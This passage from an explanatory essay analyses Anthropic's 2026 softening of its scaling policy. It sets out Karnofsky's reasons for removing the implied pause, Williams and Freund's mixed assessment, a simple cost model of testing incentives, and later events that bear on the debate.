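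Anthropic lets staff anonymously report possible breaches of its policy, and Williams and Freund note that it gives unredacted Risk Reports to employees with ordinary clearance, so more people can spot a missing test. But internal reports go to the company that decided not to run the test, and an employee who disagrees with a reasonable decision may use an outside channel to reopen it. Regulators would need technical staff, which they may not have, to separate serious reports from grievances.

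### The dispute over Anthropic's softer policy

In February 2026, Anthropic reduced the consequences of finding a danger by removing the implied promise to pause from its scaling policy. Part of Karnofsky's case for the change is that he had felt pressure under the old policy to reach reassuring conclusions. A Risk Report only has to describe the risk as it is, and he expects people to write more honestly when nothing drastic depends on their conclusion.

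He also thinks a commitment works best when it is ambitious but achievable, just as a runner goes faster trying to beat a personal best than trying to break the world record. But the higher security goals in the old policy left staff choosing between long shots and ordinary improvements. Similarly, the firm in the negligence example would meet a standard costing 50 but not one costing 200.

Karnofsky's remaining argument is that a developer may spend years unable either to show that its models are safe or to convince others that they are dangerous. He thinks that if it paused alone during that period, it would look alarmist and its rivals would benefit.

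A frank report of a danger protects people only if someone acts on it. In the worked example, a firm that tests with no duty to act leaves society's expected cost at 202. Suppose instead that frank reports sometimes lead to full safeguards, because employees insist or a regulator steps in. The softer policy then does better than the old one if this happens more often than the firm would have honestly declared the danger under the old policy. But the more often frank reports lead to safeguards, the more they cost the firm. If they did so half the time, testing would cost the firm 17, compared with 10 for not testing, and much of the old pressure would return. A rule that applied to every developer could weaken that pressure, because a firm that had to delay a launch would lose less ground if its rivals faced the same duty.

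Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic's problem is that its rivals won't stop, it should push harder for regulation that binds them all. Their first reaction to the new policy was negative. They thought dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that a report admitting such risks would cause far less alarm than a pause.

Williams and Freund became more positive after comparing Anthropic's options. It could have kept its promise and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and later used its escape clause, which would have given it a reason to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could admit openly that it would not pause alone, which they think was the best option. They also value the Risk Reports, because no other leading developer explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured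 way. But Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Williams and Freund would have liked firmer promises that would have burdened it little, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it released models above a certain level of ability. They conclude that whether the change does good overall depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond.

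Other critics think the company lost more than it gained. Many accept that the old policy was unworkable and that it was better to say so in advance than to break it quietly. But people had relied on the promise when deciding whether to trust Anthropic or work there, and Williams and Freund agree that the company had let them believe it was binding. These critics now see any new commitment as only a statement of intent. They also doubt that missing a published goal would embarrass the company as much as breaking a promise to pause, and fear that without a fixed line, danger could grow too gradually for any single moment to alarm anyone.

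Critics also use one of Karnofsky's arguments against him. He has observed that lawmakers find it easier to require what developers already do. If so, a company that withdraws its most demanding promise makes it harder to write that promise into law. The policy has also become easier to change. Anthropic revised it three times in its first 29 months, before the rewrite. According to the company's version list, it then made three more revisions between early April and late May 2026 and another in July. Frequent changes may be a sign of learning, but they make it harder for outsiders to hold the company to any version.

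Later events partly support both sides. Anthropic's declaration in November 2026 that it had met its automated-research threshold is what one would expect from Karnofsky's argument, though the company's models had also improved. Its recent delays to releases and training are evidence against the fear that a developer that hasn't promised to pause would never slow down. But the delays came in the months after the Hugging Face attack, when public pressure was unusually strong, and the six-week training delay is much shorter than the years the old policy might have required.
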